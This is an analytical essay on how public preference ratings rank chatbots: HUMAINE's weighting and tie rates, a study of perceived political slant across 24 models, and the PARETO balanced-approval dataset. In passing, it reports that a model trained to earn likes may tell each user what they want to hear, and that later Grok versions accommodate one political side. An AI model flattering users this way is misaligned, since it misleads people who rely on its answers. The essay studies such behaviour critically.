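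The last step is post-stratification. For each model, the researchers average the age adjustments, weighted by each age group's share of the population, and do the same for ethnicity and politics. They then divide the sum of the three averages by √3 and add the result to the baseline skill. Suppose a model's adjustments are −0.12 for the young, zero for the middle group and +0.12 for the old, and the groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of adults. The weighted average is 0.012, which adds 0.007 to the model's skill after division by √3. Although the young and the old disagree about this model, their adjustments nearly cancel out. Weighting has more effect on the ethnic axis, where White adults are a majority in both countries.

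The statistical model is Bayesian, so it produces thousands of plausible sets of values instead of one best estimate. The researchers rank the AI models under each set. An AI model's probability of being the best is the share of these rankings in which it comes first.

### Which models people preferred

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 95.6% of the rankings, although it placed only 13th on HELM, a collection of automated tests. DeepSeek's V3 was second, followed by Mistral's Magistral Medium and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3, whose margins of error overlapped. Many models lower down were statistically indistinguishable. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The 95.6% accounts for the uncertainty from a limited number of votes, but not for the chance that Prolific's panel differs from the public.

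The order changed with the question. Grok 3 was second on task performance but eighth on both style and fluidity. Magistral Medium was second on fluidity, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. (The paper is inconsistent about style: it puts Gemini first on every question in one passage and DeepSeek first on style in another.)

Age divided raters the most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older raters in both countries.

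Partial pooling may hide some of the disagreement between ethnic groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses 15 of the 33 models in a later release of the data, counts 14,266 votes from one ethnic group and 1,392 from another. Partial pooling keeps a group's adjustments closer to zero when the group has fewer votes, so the smaller group's ranking will look more like everyone else's.

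The result on age is compatible with Prolific's later report of June 2026, which found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how individuals judge, for instance which qualities they weigh and how readily they commit to a winner. Suppose that 52% of younger raters and 48% of older ones prefer A to B. Knowing someone's age hardly helps to guess their vote, yet A ranks above B among the young and below it among the old. In the crowded middle of a leaderboard, differences this small can move a model several places. An average shift of 2.8 ranks can therefore occur even if the young and the old have much the same taste. Prolific's introductory post also said that the demographic differences did not fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

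Older raters also declared more ties. The tie rate rose from 9.7% among those under 35 to 12.5% among those 55 or over on the overall question, and from 32% to 39% on task performance. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger users have clearer expectations of what a model should do. The pairings may also have contributed, since they were selected separately in each stratum's tournament, and some tournaments may have had closer matches than others.

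### Why most votes on trust are ties

On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the votes were ties, compared with 10% of the votes on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached a similar standard of safety, or that people may be unable to judge these qualities from an ordinary chat. In line with the second explanation, the introductory post suggests that the question did not apply to many of the conversations.

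The topics of the conversations support the second explanation. An AI model classified 71.5% of the transcripts as information seeking, and sports, technology and cooking were among the most common subjects. Someone who has asked two chatbots about last night's match has little basis for comparing their ethics. But the most common subject was health and medicine, at 12.9%, where reliability matters a great deal. In those chats, a tie could also mean that both answers sounded equally trustworthy to someone who couldn't check them. The question also combines reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety, so a rater who prefers A on one and B on another may choose a tie.

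The votes alone cannot show which explanation is right. The researchers propose testing this more directly by having people compare models in situations that raise these issues, such as requests for high-stakes advice. Until someone runs that test, the 65% is poor evidence that the models are equally safe.

High tie rates also make headlines about trust easy to misread. In late 2025 VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* reported that Google's new model had ranked first on HUMAINE. If 65% of votes on trust are ties, a model that won all the rest would have a win rate of 35% and, with ties counted as half a point, 67.5% of the points. Unless ties had become much rarer, the 69% can't be a win rate or a share of points, and it more likely describes how often the model ranked first.

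### The board in 2026

Gemini 2.5 Pro has since lost its lead. By June 2026 it was fifth of 51 models, behind three newer Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place. The board had 54 models by 10 July, when Bhatia (2026) reported in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had entered in 27th place, Luna in 36th and Sol in 38th. Google's three newer models and Claude Fable 5 still led. These standings don't include models released since July, and in November Prolific's *Leaderboards* page still described HUMAINE as a comparison of 27 models.

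The new GPT-5.6 models each had about 1,100 comparisons, which leaves a typical error of 1.5 percentage points in their win rates. Terra was expected to win 49% of its matches with Kimi K2.6 and 52% with Claude Opus 4.8, so chance alone could reverse either result. Bhatia says that this many votes are enough to place a model in a tier but not to determine its rank, and puts Terra "somewhere in the twenties". The live leaderboard now groups models into statistical tiers for the same reason.

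Sol's low position also reflects what the leaderboard measures. OpenAI built Sol for difficult reasoning and long tasks, but fewer than 3% of HUMAINE conversations involve technical assistance. Across the whole leaderboard, about four in ten votes on task performance are ties. When both models plan a trip competently, raters choose on other grounds, and they complained that Sol's answers were brief.

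### How well the sample stands in for the public

Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* describes HUMAINE's raters as a "representative pool of real people". But they come from an opt-in panel, and weighting cannot remove that limitation. It matters most for the finding on age, since older panel members may not be typical of their generation. Fast data collection may add to the problem, because the more than 2,000 people who rated the GPT-5.6 models within a day of release were probably the panel's most active members. Petrova and colleagues claim more narrowly that such a sample is better than Arena's volunteers, which is probably right, since they at least know who their raters are.

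The paper's model also leaves out education, gender and income, which Petrova and colleagues acknowledge and leave to future work. If graduates are overrepresented on the panel and prefer different models from other people, the published ranking will lean towards their choices. The June 2026 report includes education among the characteristics that together explain about 1% of how individuals judge. A large error is therefore less likely, but ranks could still shift by a few places, just as age can move ranks while explaining little about individuals.

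HUMAINE weights age, ethnicity and politics separately. For example, it gives older people and Republicans their correct shares, but not older Republicans. This isn't a problem if the three adjustments add up, as the model assumes, because the population average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It becomes a problem if older Republicans differ from what their age and party would separately predict.

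Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on tie rates by comparing the rate in each combination of groups with the rate that simple addition would predict. Combinations accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation, depending on the country and the pair of characteristics. In the US, however, no combination was more than two percentage points from its predicted rate, and chance alone typically moves the rate by 1.4 points in a cell with about 500 votes and ties around 11%. The UK had a gap of 8.5 points, but some British cells were tiny. Only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK, and chance typically moves the rate by about six points in a cell of that size.

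The researchers kept the simpler model because it is easier to interpret and because splitting people by all three characteristics at once left 47% of the cells with fewer than 100 observations. That choice is reasonable, but the test covers only how often people declare a tie. Older Republicans, for example, could have an ordinary tie rate and still prefer different models.

The source of the political weights is unclear. The paper describes all of its weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about party support, and the paper names no other source. Polls and election results would give different shares, partly because many adults do not vote. The British list also has no category for supporters of the Scottish National Party or of no party at all. These problems probably have little effect on the results, because political groups disagreed much less than age groups did.

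How the two countries are weighted could matter more. If a joint ranking were weighted by population, Americans would count about five times as much as Britons. In the June 2026 data, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK.

Repeat participation makes the margins of error somewhat too narrow, because the hierarchical model's formula has no term for the individual. It treats five votes from one person like single votes from five people with the same demographics. Petrova and colleagues say that the model handles people who take part in several tournaments, but it accounts only for their membership of several groups. In the June 2026 data, 9,681 raters had made at least two comparisons and 2,386 at least five, and people tended to judge in the same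 style each time. The effect on the ranking should be modest, because returning participants get new pairs of models. If people average 2.5 comparisons each and the correlation between one person's votes is 0.1, the margins of error should be about 7% wider.

VentureBeat called HUMAINE "vendor-neutral", and Prolific does not sell a chatbot, but it does sell access to the people who do the rating. Prolific's *End-to-end evaluation and training data. Managed for you* offers AI developers evaluations and training data from more than 300,000 participants. A leaderboard that shows the value of recruited raters is good advertising for that business, whichever model wins. The arrangement could also affect the ranking, because a developer that trains on preference data bought from Prolific's panel may fit its model to the tastes of the people who will later judge it, much as training on Arena's data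 helps on Arena's prompts. Prolific warns developers against optimising for the leaderboard.

Prolific publishes the votes along with the raters' age, ethnicity, country and politics, so outsiders can recompute the ranking with different weights. It withholds the conversations to stop developers from training on them. Without them, outsiders cannot check whether the preferred answers were correct.

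## Perceived political slant: 10,007 Americans judge 24 models

Some questions have no correct answer. People who agree on every fact about the death penalty can still disagree about abolishing it, because they weigh justice for victims and the value of a murderer's life differently. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University used public ratings to measure political slant in answers to such questions. Their paper, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, covers 24 models from eight companies. The 10,007 American respondents made 180,126 judgements, 18 each.

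### From two answers to a slant score

Earlier researchers often tested models for bias by giving them political quizzes. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), Hall objects that this hardly resembles how people use a chatbot. The three researchers instead used 30 questions that someone might plausibly type, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. They also asked respondents what else they would ask a model, and added some of their suggestions. One question was whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay at its current level (Shibu, 2025, *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*).

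Respondents compared two models' answers without seeing the models' names. According to Grimmer in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, they said which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. A simple pairwise vote could only have ranked the answers. The extra options give the scale a zero point, so the researchers can say that an answer leans left, not just that it leans further left than the other one. The pairing may still affect the ratings, because a mildly slanted answer can look balanced beside a strongly slanted one.

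The researchers averaged these judgements into a score for each model, with negative numbers indicating a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro −0.02. If the scale counts a judgement of left slant as −1, no slant as 0 and right slant as +1, a score of −0.17 means that "left" judgements outnumber "right" ones by 17 percentage points. For example, 30% of judgements could be "left", 13% "right" and 57% "no slant", so most judgements could find no slant in a model with a clearly left-leaning score.

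Accounts of the sample differ. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, calls it nationally representative, while Shibu describes the participants as Democrats and Republicans who used AI. American adults and American AI users are different populations, and the AI users probably leaned young in 2025. A sample called "representative" could also be either a random sample or one drawn from an opt-in panel.

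The balance of parties in the sample affects the score, because Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did. Suppose Republicans give a model −0.20 and everyone else gives it −0.05. If Republicans make up 30% of the sample, the model scores −0.095, and if they make up 40%, it scores −0.11. An error of 0.015 would hardly change the conclusion about o3, but it is most of the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro's score and zero. Outsiders can try other weights, because the data are available for download, according to *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, an announcement from Westwood's Polarization Research Lab.

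### Which models looked slanted

Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. On 18 of the 30 questions, they perceived a left slant in almost every model's answer. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall highlight one widely used model that respondents saw as leaning left on 24 topics. Fox Business reports a higher count for o3, which respondents saw as leaning left on 27 topics and as having no slant on three. They saw Gemini 2.5 Pro as leaning left on six topics, right on three and neither way on the other 21.

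A topic with "no slant" here may still have a small one. The 180,126 comparisons show answers about 360,000 times, or about 500 times for each model on each topic if spread evenly over 24 models and 30 topics. With judgements scored from −1 to +1 as above, the margin of error would be nearly 0.06 either way, so a topic with a true slant of −0.04 would often be classed as neutral.

OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant of any company's. Elon Musk's xAI came second, although Musk has promised an unbiased chatbot. Harrison reports that OpenAI's slant was four times Google's, but also that Google's and DeepSeek's averages were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The ratio is unstable because Google's average is so close to zero. The ratio between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is more than eight to one, and a change of 0.01 in Gemini's score would alter it considerably.

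Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. Those seven must include Google, DeepSeek or both, which is hard to reconcile with both companies' average ratings being close to neutral. The party counts may include differences small enough to be due to chance.

The most persuasive part of the result is that many Democrats saw a slant towards their own party. Republicans who already think that technology companies are liberal might find bias in any answer, but that wouldn't explain the Democrats' ratings. The models were unnamed, so neither group could judge them by their owners' reputations. Respondents could also recognise a slant to the right. On whether to abolish the death penalty, they placed the answer from Alibaba's Qwen on the left, Gemini's in the middle and the one from Amazon's Nova fairly far to the right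 (Hall 2025, *AI's Political Architecture*).

### Eighteen ratings are not eighteen people

As with HUMAINE's returning raters, several ratings from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. Someone who suspects all chatbots of liberal bias will probably find it in most of the 18 comparisons, and someone who skims may answer "neither" nearly every time.

Survey statisticians express this loss as a design effect, the factor by which a sample's structure increases the variance of an estimate. Suppose each person gives m ratings, each with variance σ², and any two ratings from the same person have a correlation of ρ (rho). The sum of one person's ratings has a variance of mσ² from the individual ratings, plus m(m − 1)ρσ² because they tend to move together. Dividing by m² gives the variance of that person's average:

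(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that m independent ratings would have, and the bracket is the design effect. With 18 ratings each and an assumed correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 17 × 0.1, or 2.7. The table shows how much depends on that assumption:

| Correlation between one person's ratings | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent ratings | Margin of error multiplied by |
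|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 180,126 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.85 | about 97,400 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | about 66,700 | 1.64 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | about 29,500 | 2.47 |
| 1 | 18 | 10,007 | 4.24 |

In the last row, each person gives the same rating all 18 times, so the study provides only as much information as one rating per person. Even then, the margin of error on a percentage would be about one point if the respondents were a simple random sample. Repeated ratings therefore do not undermine the finding that models in general look left-leaning.

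The full design effect applies to averages over everything a person rated, such as the overall slant or the gap between Republicans and Democrats. It is much smaller for a single model's score. If the software chose pairs at random, each respondent saw a given model only about 1.5 times, and the design effect for that model's score would be roughly 1.1. Comparisons between models are affected even less when the same people rate both, because a person's general tendency to see slant influences both scores.

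Adding respondents also can't make up for having only 30 questions. If a model's slant typically varies by 0.15 from topic to topic, its average over 30 topics will typically differ from its slant on political questions in general by about 0.03. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of −0.02 is smaller than that error, so while it is good evidence that the model is seen as near neutral on these 30 questions, another 30 could put it slightly to either side.

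### Telling the models to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested whether an instruction to take a neutral stance would reduce perceived slant. Respondents perceived less slant in the answers generated with this instruction and considered them higher in quality.

On the death-penalty question, for example, Qwen's original answer called for abolition because execution leaves no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. When instructed to be neutral, a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides, acknowledged uncertainty and noted that the states remain divided. Across the study, neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful".

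The effect on people's interest in using the models was smaller. Harrison reports that users in general were more likely to consider using a model that gave neutral answers, whereas the researchers claim in their own summary only a modest increase among Republicans. Saying in a survey that one would use a product again is also weaker evidence of interest than using it. The Polarization Research Lab notes that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans. That makes sense, since they had seen the most slant to begin with.

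The experiment shows that the instruction improved the ratings, but not which of the instruction's effects improved them. A neutral answer also tends to cover more arguments, and Hall told Schaul that people like it when a model makes the effort to describe them all. Some of the gain in rated quality may therefore be due to thoroughness.

### The rerun in late summer 2025

The researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025. Grok, xAI's model, now scored furthest to the left. Gemini scored close to neutral, and all the other major models scored noticeably left of it. Republicans again saw the strongest left slant in each model, but Democrats also saw one in three of the five.

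Hall compared these judgements with the respondents' ratings of quality. Democrats rated answers with a Democratic slant more highly than Republicans and independents did, and Republicans likewise favoured answers with a Republican slant. But all three groups gave much higher ratings to answers without a slant. Hall concludes that Americans, on the whole, do not want an AI that echoes their politics.

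That conclusion fits the neutrality experiment, but the comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers did not assign the slant. A reader who dislikes an answer for another reason, such as a careless argument, may rate its quality lower and also call it slanted. The halo effect in HUMAINE's ratings suggests that this is a real possibility. The result also covers only neutral questions answered by models that had not adapted to the user. Hall leaves questions that take a side and models that adapt to individual users for future work.

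### The same questions in 2026

Hall told Harrison that surveys of this size are too expensive to run regularly. When The Washington Post put the study's questions to newer models in June 2026, a reporter, rather than a public sample, classified the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 70% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and 43% for Claude Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Google's model again looked the most balanced, but the percentages are not comparable with the slant scores, because the reporter noted which arguments appeared in each answer, while the survey asked readers how the answers came across.

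The Post's test also raises a problem for the original study. Schaul gave the models instructions to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, leave the essay untitled and use no more than 30 words. Westwood and Hall had used the same instructions with a longer limit. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique of the Post's article, repeated the test on GPT-5.5 while removing these constraints, with AI judges classifying the answers:

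| Conditions for GPT-5.5 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| All the Post's instructions, as the Post reported | 80% |
| No word limit | 62% |
| No instructions at all | 34% |
| No instructions, and no questions with a fringe position | 15.8% |

The word limit, which was looser in the original study, accounts for 18 points of the drop. The other instructions, which the original study also used, account for another 28. According to the critique, the word "essay" may be responsible, since essays often argue for one side, but the differences found when testing individual sentences were within the margin of error. Nobody has shown that the instructions had the same effect on the 24 models of 2025. Still, the study's scores apply to short essays written under specific instructions, and someone who typed the same question into ChatGPT might have received a more balanced answer.

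The last row of the table concerns the questions. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post classifies a model that opposes conquest as left-leaning on this question, although most Republicans also oppose it. The critique counts a question as live only if at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

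The critique's other measurements support asking readers. On the live questions, without the extra instructions, GPT-5.5 failed to give right-leaning arguments substantive treatment in only 21.1% of its answers, yet 72.6% of the answers showed at least some preference for the left. Readers might notice when an answer mentions every argument but still favors one side, which a checklist of arguments would not detect.

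### Who should decide what counts as slanted

Hall argues for letting users decide which answers are unbiased because no expert can look up the unbiased answer to a question that depends on values, so somebody has to choose where the middle is. The alternatives are governments, which might use the power to censor, and the companies, which use their own models to grade their bias tests. Public ratings at least leave the choice to people who will use the answers.

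The researchers also argue that perception matters in its own right, because people will not trust a chatbot that they think favors the other party. Companies already collect likes and dislikes, but the three told Fox Business that a dislike doesn't reveal whether slant was the reason. A model trained to earn likes may learn to tell each user what that user wants to hear. Asking users directly about slant gives the company a more specific problem to correct.

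An accurate answer can look slanted. One of the questions in the study was whether to impose additional tariffs. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* argues that there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and that most Republicans proudly cited this evidence before Donald Trump changed the party's position. A model that gave the same answer before and after that change would have been rated further left afterward. If its developer then corrected the perceived slant, the answer might become less accurate. The Decoder similarly objects to sorting answers into left and right, because on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus.

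An evasive answer can look neutral. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's meme tweets had done more harm to society, and it replied that it was up to each person to decide. Hall uses this example to show where neutrality fails. A slant score alone would not reveal the problem, because readers have no slant to report when an answer takes no position. The quality ratings offer some protection if readers rate such answers lower.

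The middle is not necessarily impartial either. Hall concedes that a model that always presents both sides may reinforce the status quo, and Schaul reports that many scholars think middle positions tend to favour whichever side is already stronger. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides even on military conquest, and was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for it.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot resolve. They do not believe respondents were mistaking objective information for bias, since Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many topics. They also describe perceived slant as only one of several criteria that companies and policymakers might use. Hall also wants models tested for factual accuracy, and thinks they should state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming.

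The reply works well for the death penalty but is less convincing for tariffs, where much of the dispute is about prices and jobs. Agreement between the parties doesn't settle the matter, because a Democrat can recognise that an accurate account of what tariffs cost households helps the Democratic case. Both parties would then report a left slant in an accurate answer because of whom it helps. The researchers plan to test questions on which the facts are clear, and Hall suspects that a tone of simply stating facts may itself come across as bias. If it does, developers would need to know how much of a model's score comes from that tone before trying to bring the score to zero.

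Even on pure questions of value, two answers can both score zero when readers judge them very differently. On a scale from −1 to +1, an answer that 5% of readers call left-leaning and 5% call right-leaning scores zero. So does an answer that 45% call left-leaning and 45% call right-leaning, although 90% of readers find it slanted, compared with 10% for the first. Separate results for each party can expose some of these cases, and the second answer would fail a test that requires approval from both sides.

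## PARETO: approval from people on opposing sides

Stray (2025), a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, had already proposed a test of that kind in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. Stray borrowed the idea from Wikipedia, whose editors aim for articles that every major party to a dispute would accept as a fair account of its views. Under Stray's standard, called "maximum equal approval", an AI answer to a controversial question should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, and at the same rate on both.

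Stray rejects a simpler definition, under which an AI never changes anyone's mind. Developers could train a model until conversations with it left people's voting intentions unchanged, but the model would then have to withhold any fact or argument good enough to persuade someone.

In May 2026, Stray, Yang and colleagues tested the definition in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They paid 7,434 Americans from Prolific's panel to rate AI answers on 20 political issues, and released the ratings as a dataset called PARETO.

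### Sorting people by issue

The slant study compared Democrats, Republicans and independents. Stray and colleagues instead divide people into sides separately for each issue, using a question similar to one that pollsters already ask. For gun control, they found three possible questions in a polling archive. Nine surveys had asked whether it was more important to protect gun rights or control gun violence, 14 had asked about stricter laws, and 39 had asked people to choose between the right to own guns and control of gun ownership. The researchers based their question on the third because pollsters had used it most and its options best captured the disagreement. Respondents who want stricter gun control go on one side, and those who want to protect broad Second Amendment rights go on the other.

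To add up the results, the researchers label one position on each issue liberal and the other conservative. The labels apply to positions rather than people. Each participant answered questions on four issues, and most gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers. Views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with where someone stood on the main left–right divide.

The method offers no middle position. On abortion, the options are "legal in all or most cases" and "illegal in all or most cases", so someone who would allow it for the first three months has to pick one. Each side therefore includes lukewarm members as well as committed ones, which probably makes it easier for the two sides to agree.

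### Eight answers to each Reddit post

Stray and colleagues took their prompts from the discussion site Reddit and edited them lightly. Each issue has ten prompts, of which two are neutral and eight lean mildly or strongly to one side or the other. One neutral prompt asks for opinions on gun control. A strongly charged prompt asks whether the immigration authorities can arrest a neighbour who slammed a door while speaking Spanish.

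Every prompt received eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama Maverick and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, all written without step-by-step reasoning beforehand. For the other three, GPT-5.4 wrote an argument for each side, then condensed the two into a balanced answer. The balanced answer opens by acknowledging several perspectives, gives each side a paragraph of equal length and closes with the trade-offs, without choosing a side. The researchers varied which side came first, and removed bold type and headings so that formatting would not sway anyone.

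Participants read one answer on each of their four issues without learning which model had written it. They then marked their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. Five of the statements concern the answer:

- the AI summarised the issue well
- the reader approves of the answer
- it is fair
- it includes the reader's view
- it is biased against the reader's view

The other two concern the AI itself, and ask whether the reader can trust it and would use it in future.

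The 208,152 ratings come from 7,434 people, who each read four answers and rated seven statements per answer. As with HUMAINE's 119,890 judgements, the number of separate readings is much smaller, at 29,736, or about 19 for each of the 1,600 answers.

### Approval, fairness and bias move together

People who approved of an answer also tended to call it fair, say it included their view and trust the AI behind it. All seven statements correlated positively with one another once the researchers reversed the scores for "biased against my view", which had the weakest correlations. Stray and colleagues conclude that the statements measure a single underlying reaction, as studies of news credibility had found for accuracy, fairness and objectivity. They report most results for "I approve of this AI response", which received middling agreement.

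Average approval was several points lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued only for the reader's own side, but average agreement that the answer was fair was at most 2% lower. So readers considered an argument for their own side at least as fair as an answer that gave both sides equal space. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports a similar result in conversations, where people viewed chatbots that flattered them as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Asking only one side whether an answer is fair will therefore miss any bias in that side's favour, so the other side has to be asked too.

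### Finding the point of equal approval

The researchers convert each rating to a number, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with "neither" at 0.5. They then average the ratings within each side. A score of 0.68 could come from a group in which 72% agree and 28% are neutral, or from one in which 68% strongly agree and 32% strongly disagree, so it does not mean that 68% of people approve.

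One answer dominates another if it scores at least as high with both sides and higher with at least one. The answers that no other answer dominates form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. From any point on the frontier, the only way to please one side more is to please the other less. The answer of maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

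best answer = the frontier answer with the smallest |conservative score − liberal score|

Stray and colleagues make this selection separately for each issue, but their averages over all 20 issues show how it works. The gaps are differences between unrounded scores.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | none |
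| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | none |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | none |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | balanced, Claude |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | none |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | balanced, Claude, Gemini, GPT |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Claude, GPT |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | none |

Gemini, Grok and Llama drop out because other answers did at least as well with both sides. The remaining five, from most to least conservative approval, are the conservative argument, the balanced answer, Claude, GPT and the liberal argument. Liberal approval increases in the same order. The balanced answer wins because it has the smallest gap between conservative and liberal approval of the five.

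Grok's gap is just as small, but it loses because conservatives and liberals both preferred the balanced answer, by about 0.08 each. If neutrality were defined only by the gap, an answer that everyone hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

If writers could adjust an answer in tiny steps, the frontier would slope continuously downward and cross the line of equal scores at a single best point. In practice, the researchers can only choose the best of the eight answers they tested, and someone may write a better one. They also tried choosing by the ratio of the two scores and by the lower of the two. The balanced answer won on the same share of issues under all three rules.

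### Results on the 20 issues

The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues (85%) and had the best equal approval on 12 (60%). The default answers from GPT and Gemini had the best equal approval on three issues each, and Claude's did on two. Grok's default answer was on the frontier for only one issue. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and hate speech reached 0.70, while those on abortion and healthcare scored lower.

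This result is more about a way of writing answers than about a model, since GPT-5.4 wrote both the winning answers and the default answers with the strongest liberal lean. It is consistent with the slant study's finding that an instruction to be neutral improved people's ratings. Nobody tested whether Claude or Gemini would have written a better balanced answer.

Each side's approval was about 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for an argument for its own position. Stray and colleagues describe this as a loss of less than 10% and suggest that people may accept a balanced model even if a partisan one is available. That percentage is measured from zero, but even the opposing side's argument averaged 0.47 or 0.48, about 0.27 below the argument for a side's own position. The drop of 0.06 is more than a fifth of that gap.

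On some issues, approval dropped much more. People on the conservative side of the abortion debate approved of the balanced answer 26% less than of the argument for their own position, and people on the liberal side of the police funding debate approved of it 14% less. The researchers attribute such drops to readers who object to seeing the other side at all. One participant wrote that school vouchers had no second side to consider. That explanation is plausible for abortion, though a balanced answer of one short paragraph may also have made a poor case for restricting it.

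Answers to charged prompts received lower approval than answers to neutral ones, especially when they were the models' default answers. Charged questions may be harder to answer well. But the participants had not written the prompts, and many may have found them offensive. Someone who had asked such a question might rate the answer differently.

### What 186 readings can settle

If the 29,736 readings were spread evenly, each combination of issue and answer type would have about 186, or 93 from each side. If individual ratings typically differ from their average by 0.3, the margin of error is about 0.06 for one side's score and nearly 0.09 for the gap between the two sides. The margin for the gap is wider when the sides are uneven, at about 0.11 with 149 people on one side and 37 on the other.

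Claude's average gap of 0.06 is too small to distinguish from that noise on any single issue. Some of the balanced answer's 12 wins could therefore have gone to Claude or Gemini, and some of its losses could have been wins. The largest losses are less likely to be due to noise. The 26% drop on abortion is too big to be chance alone, although the most extreme of 40 results (20 issues with two sides each) will usually be somewhat exaggerated.

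The averages are much more reliable, because each side contributes about 1,860 readings per type of answer. That puts the margin of error on the overall gap at about 0.02, so the liberal leans of GPT, Llama, Gemini and Claude are real for this set of prompts and participants. Claude's place on the frontier in the table is less certain, because it depends entirely on liberals preferring Claude to the balanced answer by 0.01.

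Quotas affect these results less than they affected the slant scores. Stray and colleagues aimed for a sample that was 45% conservative, 15% moderate and 40% liberal. They raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 for conservatives, who were harder to find. Since they average each side separately, too many liberals would not tilt the comparison. It would still matter if the conservatives who join a survey panel are unusually comfortable with AI or with opposing arguments. The participants were also fairly young, with an average age of 40.

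### The reasons people wrote

After each answer, participants explained what they liked or disliked. The researchers used AI models to list common reasons and tag the comments, and they checked the lists by hand. They examined the 37% of readings that averaged at least 0.75 across the seven statements and the 8% that averaged 0.25 or less.

Among people who liked a balanced answer, 88% mentioned its respectful tone and 66% its even-handedness. They were less likely than people who liked a default answer to praise it for being clear and concise (72% against 82%) or to mention factual accuracy (13% against 24%). People who liked an answer that argued for one side were more likely than others to say that it agreed with them or took a reasoned position.

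Only 4% of readers strongly disliked the balanced answer, but 45% of their comments called it one-sided or incomplete, even though both sides had paragraphs of the same length. News researchers have found the same reaction, which they call the hostile media effect. People with strong opinions see careful coverage as biased against them. Stray worried that this effect might limit equal approval to 20% on a question as bitter as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. PARETO's scores are far more encouraging, but none of its 20 issues is about a current war.

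### Two results for Grok

Grok's average lean in PARETO was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. When the slant researchers reran their study in late summer 2025, Grok was the furthest left of the major models. The choice of topics is unlikely to explain the difference, because Stray and colleagues drew on the slant study when choosing theirs.

PARETO tested Grok 4.1, which is newer than any model in the rerun. xAI's updates have changed Grok's politics. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes tests by The New York Times in which updates up to July 2025 had moved Grok to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 in conversations where the user had first revealed a political identity. Grok 4.3 had stopped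 accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. Neither comparison includes Grok 4.1, so a political difference between the Grok versions in the two studies is likely but not proven.

The prompts also differed. The slant researchers deliberately began without leading questions, as *AI's Political Architecture* explains, whereas eight in ten of PARETO's prompts lean left or right. A model that goes along with the person asking would lean left on half of those and right on the other half, so its average could be near zero. If Grok 4.1 goes along mainly with conservatives, as Timoneda found for its successor, such prompts would push its average to the right.

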